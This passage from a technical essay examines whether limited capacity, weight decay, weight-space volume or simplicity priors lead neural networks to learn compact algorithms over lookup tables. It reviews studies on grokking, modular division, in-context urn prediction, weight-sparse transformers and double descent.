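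Even if additional weights were much less valuable, Llama 3 8B would still benefit greatly from storing things compactly. Yet it is one of the models in which Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics for arithmetic. The scaling law gives the average value of additional weights, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent can find a more compact solution that would free weights already in use.

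## Other costs on complexity in gradient training

By the scaling-law estimate, Chinchilla has more than enough capacity for the structure in its text, and researchers often train networks far larger than their tasks require. When such a network finds a compact solution, limited capacity can't be the reason. Weight decay is one candidate, since it shrinks every weight unless fitting the data keeps that weight large. Compact solutions may also occupy more of the space of possible weights, so that a noisy search tends to end in one. Random weights also produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, so networks are biased toward simple functions before training begins.

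### Weight norm and program length

In its usual form, weight decay multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each training step:

w ← (1 − ηρ)w − η × (gradient step).

Here η is the step size and ρ is the decay coefficient, often 0.1. Weight decay favours a small sum of squared weights, which is a description length under a Gaussian code. Such a code misses many patterns that a short program could exploit, but a theorem from November 2026 links small weights to short programs.

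Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped networks, which apply one block of weights again and again and gain one more position of memory at each pass. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed spacing δ. Among all such networks that compute a function f, whatever their size, take the one with the smallest sum of |w|ᵖ, where p = 2 gives the sum of squares. Then

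smallest Σ|w|ᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. The choice of p makes no difference because a weight of size δ, the smallest possible, adds exactly 1 to the left side. The cheapest networks consist almost entirely of such weights, so the norm in effect counts the nonzero weights.

One half of the proof turns a network with s nonzero weights into a program. Removing the neurons that receive no nonzero weight leaves at most about s neurons, so stating where each weight belongs takes about log₂ s bits. Stating its value takes fewer. Adding a fixed piece of code that runs looped networks gives a program of about s log₂ s bits. K(f) cannot be larger than that, so s must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

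The other half turns a program into a network. When weights are either 0 or δ, a nonzero weight's position in a large matrix carries much more information than its value. Musat therefore encodes a K-bit program in the positions of about K/log₂ K nonzero entries in one square matrix. A small circuit reads the matrix one entry at a time, and a fixed set of other weights executes the program. The reading circuit needs on the order of K/(log₂ K)² weights, a share of the total that approaches zero as K grows.

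The approach to the limit is slow. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but the matrix in the proof has about 375,000. At a trillion bits, the matrix still has about twice as many as the formula gives. This gap hardly matters when comparing a one-line rule with a table of trillions of bits, but the theorem does not rank two solutions of similar length.

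Musat also proves that minimizing the loss plus a penalty on the norm gives, in the limit, the same total code length as the best two-part code. For this to hold, each unit of norm must add about as many bits to the penalty as the base-2 logarithm of that total. For OPEN-1B's text, this is about 40 bits for each of the smallest nonzero weights. A thousandfold error in guessing the total would change the figure by only 10 bits, so a designer could get close. But engineers do not set the usual weight-decay coefficient of 0.1 this way, and the common optimizer AdamW applies the decay separately from the gradient, so, as Musat notes, weight decay can no longer be interpreted as a prior.

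The more serious limitation is that the theorem describes global optima rather than training. Gradient descent would have difficulty finding the network in the proof, since changing one entry of the matrix changes the program, and most changes to a program break it. Standard language models also have a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, although a model that writes out intermediate text can in effect loop.

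For ordinary networks without loops, Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates the weights to the size of a circuit, meaning the number of AND, OR and NOT gates it contains. Circuit size differs from program length because a circuit needs new gates for every repeated step, so a short program that runs for a long time has a large circuit. In simplified form, Jacot's measure of the weights is

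R = Σ |wᵢ| × (sensitivity of the output to wᵢ).

If R is small, one can delete most connections at random, strengthen the rest to compensate, and keep the error below ε with about R²/ε² connections. A small circuit can also be converted into a network with small R. But the two bounds differ, so minimizing R guarantees only a circuit of at most the square of the smallest possible size, which might mean a million gates where a thousand would suffice.

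No known method for finding the smallest circuit does much better than trying every possibility. Jacot hopes that gradient descent can, because of a result about functions that are hard to approximate, for which the circuit must grow faster than 1/ε² as the allowed error ε shrinks. The sum of two such functions is hardly more complex than the two together. Gradient descent can often solve problems with this property, called convexity, but it is not known whether it can solve this one. Weight decay also reduces a different quantity from R, which weights each connection by its effect.

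### How weight decay can replace a table

In 2023, Varma and colleagues gave a more concrete account to explain grokking, the late switch from memorizing to generalizing seen in the small transformer for modular addition. Even after the network gets every training question right, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the scores for the correct answers rise. Higher scores require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm. When a network contains both a table and an algorithm, it can lower its norm without losing accuracy by relying more on the efficient circuit, so the other gradually fades.

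A lookup table's norm grows with each item it stores, while the algorithm's norm stays about the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the algorithm needs a squared norm of 1,000 and each memorized answer adds 0.5. The table then has the smaller norm only if there are fewer than 2,000 training questions. This predicts that a network that has already generalized will go back to memorizing if it is trained further on a set smaller than the crossover, the size at which the two norms are equal. Varma and colleagues tested this and saw networks return to memorizing.

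The two-part code has a similar crossover, where the general rule begins to save more than the 600 bits needed to describe it. Neither crossover depends on the network's capacity. The transformer for modular addition had over 200,000 weights and only about 3,830 training questions, so it had ample capacity to store the answers, but it still replaced the table with the algorithm. Of all the evidence on weight decay, this comes closest to showing that a penalty on complexity has an effect even when the network has capacity to spare.

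Weight decay penalizes the norm of the weights, though, and norm can be a poor guide to what a network computes. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Halving all the weights that feed such a layer cuts their squared norm to a quarter and leaves the output unchanged. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers that reached the same weight norm and training loss by different routes. Their error on new images still differed, depending on the step size earlier in training. Efficiency in the sense of Varma and colleagues is therefore a reason why weight decay can remove a lookup table, but a small norm is not proof that it has removed one.

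### Weight decay in a single pass

In grokking experiments, the network sees the same questions thousands of times. D'Angelo and colleagues also studied language models that see each text about once, and concluded that weight decay works in these models mainly by changing the optimization. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on about 3.3 billion tokens. Even without decay, the loss on new text was almost the same as on the training text, so there was no overfitting to prevent. Decay coefficients of 0.1 and 0.3 still gave a lower final training loss than no decay.

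In their explanation, the optimizer's steps are roughly the same size however large the weights are, so each step turns a small weight vector further than a large one. The effective step size is therefore η divided by the norm of the weights, and decay keeps it larger by limiting the norm. To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without decay and adjusted η throughout so that the effective step size matched that of a run with decay. The two loss curves coincided for the whole run. The match required 32-bit arithmetic, because the run without decay diverged in the less precise 16-bit format that most large models use.

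This is good evidence that the lower loss does not depend on a penalty on large weights. However, it comes from a small model, and two networks with identical loss curves can still have different description lengths.

Later experiments found that the best coefficient depends heavily on the amount of fresh text. In the table, the best coefficient is the one that gave the lowest loss on new text.

| Network | Training text | Best coefficient |
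|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 billion weights | 20 tokens per weight | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 4 billion weights | 20 tokens per weight | 1.0 |
| 1 billion weights | 140 tokens per weight | 0.1 |
| 150 million weights | 200 million tokens, 16 passes | 0.8 |
| 300 million weights | 200 million tokens, 16 passes | 1.6 |
| 600 million and 1.4 billion weights | 200 million tokens, 8 passes | 3.2 |

The first three rows come from Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, and the rest from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds a case between Han and colleagues' two ratios, in which a model with a billion weights, trained once on 96 billion different tokens, gained nothing from decay and converged faster without it. If the trend continues, decay should matter even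 less for a model such as Llama 3 8B, with 1,875 tokens per weight. The trend alone does not distinguish between the two readings of decay, because a description-length penalty would also shrink relative to the average loss as the number of tokens grew.

Weight decay does affect what a single-pass network contains. Han and colleagues found that models pretrained with more decay did better after fine-tuning, sometimes despite a higher loss beforehand. They also measured an effect on the attention matrices, which determine how much a transformer uses each earlier token. An attention score depends on the product of two weight matrices. Among all pairs of matrices with the same product, the smallest sum of squared entries is twice the sum of the product's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in each of its main directions. Penalizing the sum of singular values tends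 to drive the small ones to zero. If only 50 nonzero singular values remain in a 1,000 by 1,000 product, about 100,000 numbers are enough to specify it instead of a million. This reduces the description length, though it doesn't amount to finding an algorithm.

Weight decay also gradually erases stored items that do not recur in training. In D'Angelo and colleagues' default settings, the step size starts at 0.0006 and falls tenfold over 50,000 steps. With a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient after the start would shrink to about 19% of its initial value by the end. With a coefficient of 0.3, less than 1% would remain. A serial number that appears only early in training would therefore fade, unless the weights that store it are also useful for something else. A frequently used lookup table survives because it keeps receiving gradient.

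With repeated text, weight decay behaves much more like a penalty on stored information. Kim and colleagues' largest network could hold about 3 to 5 billion bits, at 2 to 3.6 bits per weight. Its 200 million training tokens take about a billion bits to encode even with a good predictor, so the network could have stored the whole text several times over. With standard decay, it did worse on new text than a network less than half its size. When Kim and colleagues tuned the decay for each size, the loss on new text fell steadily as networks grew. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that a decay coefficient of 1.0 removes about 70% of the extra loss due to repetition. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that more repetition calls for much stronger decay, particularly in small models.

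However, training with strong decay did not produce the best predictor that a network of a given size could represent. Kim and colleagues estimated that even an infinitely large network trained with tuned decay would have a loss of 3.43. Averaging the outputs of three networks with 300 million weights each gave a lower loss, and so did a single network of that size trained to imitate a group of eight networks.

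### Counting the weight settings that work

A solution that tolerates imprecise weights takes fewer bits to describe, as bits-back coding shows. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, uses this tolerance to replace the classical penalty of (k/2) log₂ n bits for k parameters.

The classical description length of ½ log₂ n bits per weight, where n is the number of data items, assumes that the average loss rises as the square of a weight's distance from its best value. If the loss rises only as the fourth power, the weight can be stored on a coarser grid, with spacing proportional to the fourth root of 1/n instead of the square root, and needs ¼ log₂ n bits. A weight with no effect on the loss needs no bits. For a million items, the three lengths are about 10, 5 and 0 bits.

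In a network, the weights interact, and the region of settings that keep the loss within ε of its minimum can have a complicated shape. Its volume still follows a general law as ε shrinks:

V(ε) ≈ c · εʳ · (log 1/ε)ᵐ⁻¹.

The exponent r is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. An ordinary statistical model with k parameters has r = k/2. In a neural network, r is usually smaller. For example, two weights a and b in series multiply the input by ab. If the right answer is always zero, the loss is proportional to a²b², so it is zero whenever either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other. Here r is ½ instead of 1.

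Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that a two-part code exists whose length exceeds that of a code based on the true source of the data by

r log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant.

The code gives each predictor a name whose length is minus the logarithm of the share of weight space that produces nearly the same predictions, so predictors that many weight settings can produce get short names. The proof assumes that data items are independent, that the network can match their source exactly, and that every outcome has a minimum probability. Human text and language models violate at least the first two assumptions.

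For a trained network, the relevant quantity is the local learning coefficient, which is the same exponent for the region around one solution. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large transformer, so Urdshals and colleagues estimated it. They started from the trained weights, took noisy gradient steps while a penalty held the weights nearby, and recorded how much the loss rose on average. A larger rise means that a smaller share of nearby weight settings have low loss. They then tested how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. They used Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many stages of training.

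Over a large range of training steps, the number of different values each weight needed under the coarsest tolerable rounding was nearly linear in the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98), and both rose during training. The linear fit leaves out some checkpoints, though, and doesn't quite match the theory. In the paper's derivation, the coefficient should be proportional to the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values. Linear and logarithmic relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range, so the result is stronger evidence for a close link than for the formula.

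The tolerance of 0.5 is also large. If the loss uses natural logarithms, it is about 0.7 bits per token, six times the loss Chinchilla incurs from its limited size, although other tolerances gave similar results. The comparison follows models as they learn, so it is evidence that the coefficient reflects how much a network has stored, but it does not compare an algorithm with a table at equal loss.

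There is a reason to expect the algorithm to have the lower coefficient. If a solution fixes only k weights, including the zeros that cut off the rest of the network, and leaves all the others free, then r is at most k/2. A circuit that occupies a small part of a network therefore has a large volume. But the bound depends on the number of fixed weights rather than the number of lines of code. If a transformer has to carry out the same operation in twelve layers, the weights in each layer must be right, and the operation adds up to twelve times as much to the bound as one copy would.

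### What random networks compute

The same idea of volume applies to an untrained network. Each random draw of the weights gives a function, and if some functions come up much more often than others, the architecture has a built-in prior over functions.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured this prior for functions that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1. Each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each possible input, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ functions. They drew random weights 100 million times for a network of ten layers with 40 units each, and estimated the complexity K of each resulting string with a standard compression method. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. Since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, simple functions as a group came up about as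 often as complex ones.

Larger initial weights weakened the bias toward simple functions. When the weights were drawn with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that nearly every draw produced one.

Next they trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until all the answers were correct, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set. The networks with small initial weights made far fewer test errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit did no better than chance on any target.

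In an experiment directly relevant to limited capacity, they discarded every solution above a maximum complexity and varied that maximum. All the learners did best when the maximum equalled the target's complexity. As it rose further, the random learner's errors grew in proportion, while those of the network with small initial weights hardly changed. A learner therefore needs a well-chosen limit if it has no bias towards particular functions, but not if it has a strong bias towards simple ones. The networks' size was not a constraint, since they had well over 10,000 weights to represent 128 bits.

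The same pattern appeared in image recognition. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs made more errors on new images when they had larger initial weights or more layers. Random sampling again showed that larger initial weights made complex functions more common, with complexity now measured by how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. But these systems were too large for the researchers to calculate how well functions of each complexity fit the data, so they rely on the similarity to the earlier pattern.

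A coding argument partly explains such a preference. If the network produces a function with probability P, a code based on the network can specify the function in −log₂ P bits. The function's complexity is therefore at most −log₂ P plus the length of a description of the network and the sampling procedure, so probable functions must be simple. But a function with a very short program can still be extremely rare among random networks. For example, whether the number of 1s in the input is even is a one-line rule, but nothing in this argument makes it likely. The compression method has a similar limitation, since it detects repeated stretches of a string but not the program behind a string that looks irregular.

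Musat looked for the same preference in looped networks and did not find it. As networks with independently drawn weights grew larger, either those with a small norm almost never came up, or almost none produced any output. This leaves open whether another way of drawing the weights would work.

A preference for simple functions can also favour the wrong ones. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems that have puzzled engineers for decades are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so a very simple solution that works on the training data probably relies on a shortcut. Mingard and colleagues saw something like this in networks with small initial weights, where the function found most often was typically simpler than the target. In language, the simplest rule that fits most cases is often a heuristic.

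### Does training sample by volume?

If training drew weights at random from those that fit the data, it would be far more likely to pick them from larger regions. Suppose two solutions have the same loss on a million items, and their learning coefficients differ by 10, as they would if one needed 20 more ordinary parameters. Bayes' rule then favours the solution with the smaller coefficient by about a million to the tenth power, or 10⁶⁰ to one. This preference does not weaken as the network gets bigger.

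In small experiments, gradient descent gives results similar to those of random sampling, although it does not sample at random. Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks would learn. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that a random network produces a function of that complexity by the chance that such a function fits the training set. Their prediction captured the main trends across 1,000 training runs for each target. They also cite a 2021 comparison on several datasets and architectures, in which gradient descent found particular functions roughly as often as random sampling would.

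Noise in the gradient may be part of the reason. Each step uses only a small batch of data, so the weights keep jittering. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that, for image classifiers, this acts like an added penalty on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights, which would favor solutions where the weights can change with little effect on the outputs. The noise disappears when the training loss reaches zero, and weight decay prevents that. Consistent with the conjecture, measured sensitivity fell as they raised the product of step size and decay coefficient, but they have not proved it.

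These cases differ greatly from language model training. The small experiments restarted training from new random weights a thousand times, so there were many chances for a run to end in a large region. Pretraining starts once and makes a single pass through the data. If moving from a set of heuristics to an algorithm requires passing through weights that predict badly, noise may not move the network past them in the time available, however large the region that implements the algorithm. Mingard and colleagues themselves suggest that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the one present at initialization.

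### Choosing between equal predictors

The network that learned sums modulo twenty unstated primes is a useful test because next-token loss favors neither its twenty answer tables nor a single algorithm. A limit on weights also favors neither if the network has enough weights for both.

Weight decay is the best-supported candidate for breaking such a tie. It acts at every step, even when the two solutions predict equally well, and in the grokking experiments it replaced a lookup table with an algorithm. It can do this only once the algorithm has begun to form, because shrinking weights does not build a circuit. In long runs on fresh text, where the best coefficient is small, weight decay may also be too weak to complete the replacement.

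The twenty tables probably constrain more weights than the algorithm does. If so, volume would break the tie in the algorithm's favour, but only if noise can move the network from one solution to the other. The prior of random networks matters mainly at the start, when it makes a simple function likely to be the first that fits. Early in pretraining, that function may well be a heuristic.

None of these pressures measures program length directly. A program can define an operation once and call it twelve times, but a standard transformer that uses the operation in twelve layers needs twelve sets of weights. Each set adds to the norm and restricts more weights. A looped network, like a program, can store the operation once, which is partly why Musat can connect the smallest norm with the shortest program.

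## Experiments that vary the number of weights

The argument that scarce weights select compact algorithms has four premises:

1. The limit binds, so the network has no room for everything that would lower its loss.
2. A compact algorithm saves more loss per unit of capacity than the tables and heuristics that compete with it.
3. A solution that is short as a program also takes up little capacity in the network's architecture.
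4. Training finds that solution.

If all of these conditions hold, replacing a table with an algorithm frees capacity for other useful information and so lowers the loss. If any of them fails, a network with too few weights can still use them for shortcuts. Researchers can test the argument by training networks of several sizes on the same data and comparing what they learn. However, a network may fail to learn a compact algorithm either because the algorithm takes up too much capacity or because training didn't find it.

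### Division modulo a prime

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers to divide modulo a prime p. The quotient a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. Modulo 7, for example, 3/5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Each network trained repeatedly on half of the p(p − 1) possible questions and was tested on the other half. The main experiments used ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten runs at each network size.

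Song and Ye first trained networks on random answers, following Morris and colleagues, and measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight, compared with the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues had reported. Part of the difference probably comes from dropout and a weight-decay coefficient of 1.0, which both make memorizing harder. For p = 113, storing the 6,328 training answers one by one takes about 43,000 bits, so at 0.785 bits per weight a network needs about 55,000 weights to memorize them.

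The smallest networks learned neither the training questions nor the test questions. In somewhat larger networks, training and test accuracy rose together. Still larger networks grokked, generalizing only after they had memorized the training questions.

Grokking began only in networks with more weights than they needed to store the table, which suggests that a shortage of weights was not what made the middle group generalize at once. For p = 107, a table needs about 49,000 weights. Networks of width 62 have about 137,000, nearly three times as many, and at least one of the ten runs at this size still generalized without delay. At width 64, all ten runs memorized first.

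Speed predicted the start of grokking much better. Song and Ye measured how many passes through the data a network needed to memorize random answers with the same total information, and how many it needed to answer unseen division questions. Memorizing time depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the answers would fill:

memorizing time ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f) passes.

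Memorizing answers that filled a tenth of the capacity took about 37 passes, while memorizing answers that filled half of it took about 3,100. In small networks, generalizing was therefore faster than memorizing. Grokking began near the size at which memorizing and generalizing took equally long. Across the ten primes, the rank correlation between predicted and observed sizes was 0.988, but the observed size was about 32% below the predicted one, and the gap changed with the training settings. Predictions that included the size at which the two times are equal were much better than those based on capacity alone. Ten primes are a small sample, though, and Song and Ye measured capacity only in networks up to width 22.

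In this account, a shortage of weights still matters because it slows memorizing long before it makes memorizing impossible, so it affects even networks with more than enough capacity to memorize. But it also slows learning of the algorithm. In the fitted formula, doubling the number of weights cuts the time to generalize by slightly more than half. Small networks skipped the memorizing stage because their size delayed memorizing even more than it delayed generalizing. Under strong weight decay, the larger networks eventually learned the algorithm too, so size had more effect on whether a network memorized first than on whether it eventually learned the algorithm.

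The same experiments also suggest that a transformer needs many weights to implement an algorithm. For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that succeeded were only slightly smaller than those that could have stored the table. Song and Ye correctly conclude that gradient descent finds solutions more compact than the data, but the margin is narrow. A few lines of code can divide modulo 113, while these networks needed tens of thousands of weights. One reason is that this kind of transformer must learn a separate vector for each of the p numbers. As p grows, a table grows roughly as p², the set of vectors as p, and a program only as log p. For large primes, the learned algorithm is still more compact than the table, but by much less than program length suggests. Even smaller networks might be able to represent the algorithm, since training stopped after 5,000 passes.

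Larger primes also made consistent grokking rarer. Song and Ye's fitted formulas predicted that no network size would memorize first in every run once the prime exceeded about 168. In tests, some sizes still did at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199. This fits the earlier observation that a table becomes less worthwhile as the number of possible questions grows.

### A binding limit that did not produce a rule

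The results in *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) appear to match the scarcity argument's prediction exactly. Barron and White trained small transformers on sums and differences of single digits, leaving out the four that combine 5 and 7. A network with 1,460 weights answered all four correctly in ten attempts each. Networks with about 5,000, 20,000 and 10.6 million weights answered every training question correctly but none of the missing four.

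Four questions are very few, and the researchers reported each network's best score over the whole of training. The small network also failed on larger numbers. On questions with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single digits, it got none of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. It had answered missing single-digit questions without learning to add. It may also have had room to memorize the training answers, since all 196 take about 830 bits and 1,460 weights could hold about 1,100 bits even at Song and Ye's low rate.

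A second experiment is more informative because the limit on weights clearly constrained the network. Barron and White added 50 facts about capital cities to the arithmetic. A network with about 6,600 weights had learned each set fully when trained on it alone, but when trained on both it got only 88% of the capitals and about 95% of the sums right. Learning a rule for the sums would have freed weights for the capitals, yet the network still failed on every question that combined 5 and 7. Barron and White say that the shortage of weights should have pushed it towards the rule. The smallest network, which had done well on arithmetic alone, fell to 31% on addition.

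So a limit on the number of weights can constrain a network without making it learn a rule. The experiment doesn't show which of the other premises failed. In such a small transformer, the rule may have needed more weights than the table did, or training may have failed to find the rule.

### Remembering urns or counting balls

Both of these studies repeated the same questions many times. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) came closer to pretraining by generating new sequences at every step, so that only the underlying tasks were repeated. In one of its three settings, each task is an urn with its own mixture of ball types, and a transformer has to predict the next ball in a sequence drawn from one of D urns.

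The network can predict the next ball in two ways. A memorizing predictor stores the contents of all D urns, works out which of them fit the draws so far, and averages their predictions. A generalizing predictor counts the balls drawn so far and predicts from the counts, which also works for new urns. The memorizing predictor has a lower loss on the training urns, but its description gets longer with each additional urn. The other two settings, fitting linear relationships and matching items to labels, allow the same two approaches.

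With few urns, the networks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and with many they behaved like the generalizing one. At intermediate numbers they generalized first and switched to memorizing as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the balance with a formula for the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing:

γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much memorizing reduces the average loss. The researchers estimated K_M and K_G, the program lengths of the two predictors, by compressing the code and data for each. The exponent β converts program length into a penalty for a transformer. The formula resembles a two-part code, except that evidence from the data grows more slowly than N.

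The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the networks' outputs in each setting and mixed the two predictors in the resulting proportions. The mixture matched the trained networks closely throughout training. For linear relationships, it explained 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs on average.

Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with the width of their feed-forward layers. Small changes in β have a large effect. If the memorizing program is 10,000 bits long and the generalizing one 1,000, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the difference between their penalties from 68 bits to 8. These results are what we would expect if scarce weights acted like a penalty on complexity that weakened as networks grew.

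Wurgaft and colleagues inferred the complexity penalty from the networks' behaviour, however, and did not look for it in the weights. The training loss contains no such term. A wider network may simply learn the urns sooner, as Song and Ye's larger networks memorized sooner, and a formula fitted to outputs could represent that difference in speed as a weaker complexity penalty. The preference for the simpler predictor was also temporary in many cases. It ended once the accumulated reduction in loss outweighed the penalty, and even with many urns the outputs drifted slowly towards memorizing.

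The close fit also doesn't show that transformers can generally implement short programs with few resources. Wurgaft and colleagues call their simple conversion from program length to the resources a transformer needs a crucial limitation. Only two predictors compete in these tasks, and one of them gets longer with every added urn, so many measures of size would rank them in the same order. A harder test would compare two short programs, one of which needs many more layers or weights than the other.

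### Rules with exceptions

A language model needs both rules and stored facts. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) illustrates this with English verbs. "Jump" becomes "jumped" by a rule, but the past tense of "go" has to be memorized. The paper defines a mathematical task that requires both. Each input is a list of d random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Most labels follow a linear rule, which gives the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers. The rest, a fraction ε, are random. The random labels aren't marked, and the learner must apply the rule to new inputs while recalling the random labels it has seen.

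A linear classifier has d weights, the same number as the rule, so it can store exceptions only by moving those weights away from the values that express the rule. When one in ten labels was random, no strength of regularization kept both kinds of error low.

A wider learner passes the inputs through many fixed, random, nonlinear units and learns one weight for each unit. The part of its output that is linear in the inputs can learn the rule. The nonlinear part varies so much from one input to another that it can correct the label of a stored exception with little effect on new inputs. When the two parts are in the right proportion, a very wide learner recalls every exception and applies the rule as well as training with a squared loss allows. In one example, its error on new inputs is 20.84%, compared with 20.08% for the best possible predictor.

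The linear classifier can also reach 20.84%, but only with regularization that prevents it from storing many of the exceptions. In this case, extra weights therefore let a learner store the exceptions without applying the rule less well, but they don't improve the rule itself. If the nonlinear part makes up too large a proportion of a wide learner, the learner stores everything but applies the rule less well.

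Farné and colleagues then tried networks that learn their own internal features. They used 6,144 photographs, in which cats and dogs had the correct labels and 1,228 cars had random ones. After training, they fixed the features and refitted only the final layer at different regularization strengths. With features from a four-layer network, the final layer that was best at telling new cats from new dogs also recalled the label of every car. With features from a two-layer network, some of the conflict between classifying new animals and recalling the car labels remained.

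These results are evidence against the idea that a network must run out of capacity before it learns a rule. They are less relevant to whether a network learns algorithms or heuristics, because all the learners in the theory can easily represent and find a linear rule, and the task has no simple shortcut that gives most of the same answers. A language model with spare capacity could store many shortcuts as easily as many facts.

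### Limiting the nonzero weights

Researchers can also limit the number of connections within a network without making the network smaller. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

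They then studied 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as possible while keeping the loss below a fixed level. The part that remains is called a circuit, and its size is its number of connections. At equal pretraining loss, circuits in sparse networks were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double quotation marks, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

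Allowing fewer nonzero weights raised the pretraining loss. But when Gao and colleagues kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and enlarged the network, the loss fell and the circuits became smaller. Enlarging the network also lengthens its description, because the positions of the nonzero weights must be specified. For a million nonzero weights, this takes about 8.1 million bits in a network with 100 million weights and 11.4 million bits in one with a billion. The larger choice of positions seems to let the network separate its tasks more cleanly. The number of nonzero weights alone is therefore a poor predictor of how compact the learned circuits will be.

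Even a tiny circuit can implement a heuristic. One of the tasks was to decide whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues traced a circuit for this task that has only four connections. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average shrinks in a long list, so the network closes a nested list with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment makes the network likely to add too many. Gao and colleagues found that long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability.

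An exact procedure for matching brackets takes a few lines of code. In a transformer, though, an attention head already averages over earlier text, while keeping an exact count takes additional machinery. The solution that needed the fewest weights was therefore not the shortest correct program. This single circuit doesn't refute the premise that short programs need few weights in a network, but it is a case where a tight limit on weights produced a neat shortcut.

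The measured circuit sizes also call for some caution. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found smaller circuits in sparse networks for two out of three tasks, with a weaker effect for the third. It also applied the same deletion method to a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method still found a circuit of about 30 units with over 95% accuracy, although the network had never learned this task. The circuit for the real task, choosing between "he" and "she", had about 10 units. Some circuits had also lost attention patterns that the full network relied on. Deleting parts of a network can therefore create a small circuit that the full network did not use. The replication attributes this problem to the deletion method and leaves open whether sparse training itself makes computation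 more compact.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some evidence that it does. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary transformers. But an easily explained weight may be part of either a heuristic or an algorithm.

### Larger networks that generalize better

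Adding weights often makes networks generalize better, but it should make them generalize worse if a limited number of weights were the main source of compact solutions. In double descent, error on new data rises as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then falls again as the network grows beyond that size.

Fitting a straight-line relationship by least squares shows why. Suppose there are n = 100 examples with random inputs, noise of variance 1 in the answers, and p weights. When several settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, take the one with the smallest sum of squares. The expected error that the noise adds on new data is

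p/(n − p − 1) for fewer weights than examples, and n/(p − n − 1) for more.

The error added by noise is 1.0 with 50 weights, 10 with 90, 11 with 110, 1.0 with 200 and 0.1 with 1,000. Near 100 weights, the network has almost no freedom in how it fits the examples, so the noise forces the weights to extreme values. With 1,000, many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, and the smallest of these settings spreads the effect of the noise thinly. However, when the examples are few, a fit with this many weights also misses part of the true relationship.

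A defender of scarcity can point out that the improvement depends on a preference for small weights, not on extra weights alone. In this example, the preference comes from starting gradient descent at zero, without an explicit penalty. Double descent also concerns networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, usually after many passes. A language model such as OPEN-1B, whose training text takes hundreds of times more bits than its weights can store, is far from fitting its data that closely.

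Double descent is also compatible with limited weights helping a network that would otherwise have just enough to memorize its training data. In the least-squares example, 50 weights do as well as 200, and both do far better than 100. Morris and colleagues saw improvement once they had more text than the network could memorize, which is the side of the curve with too few weights.

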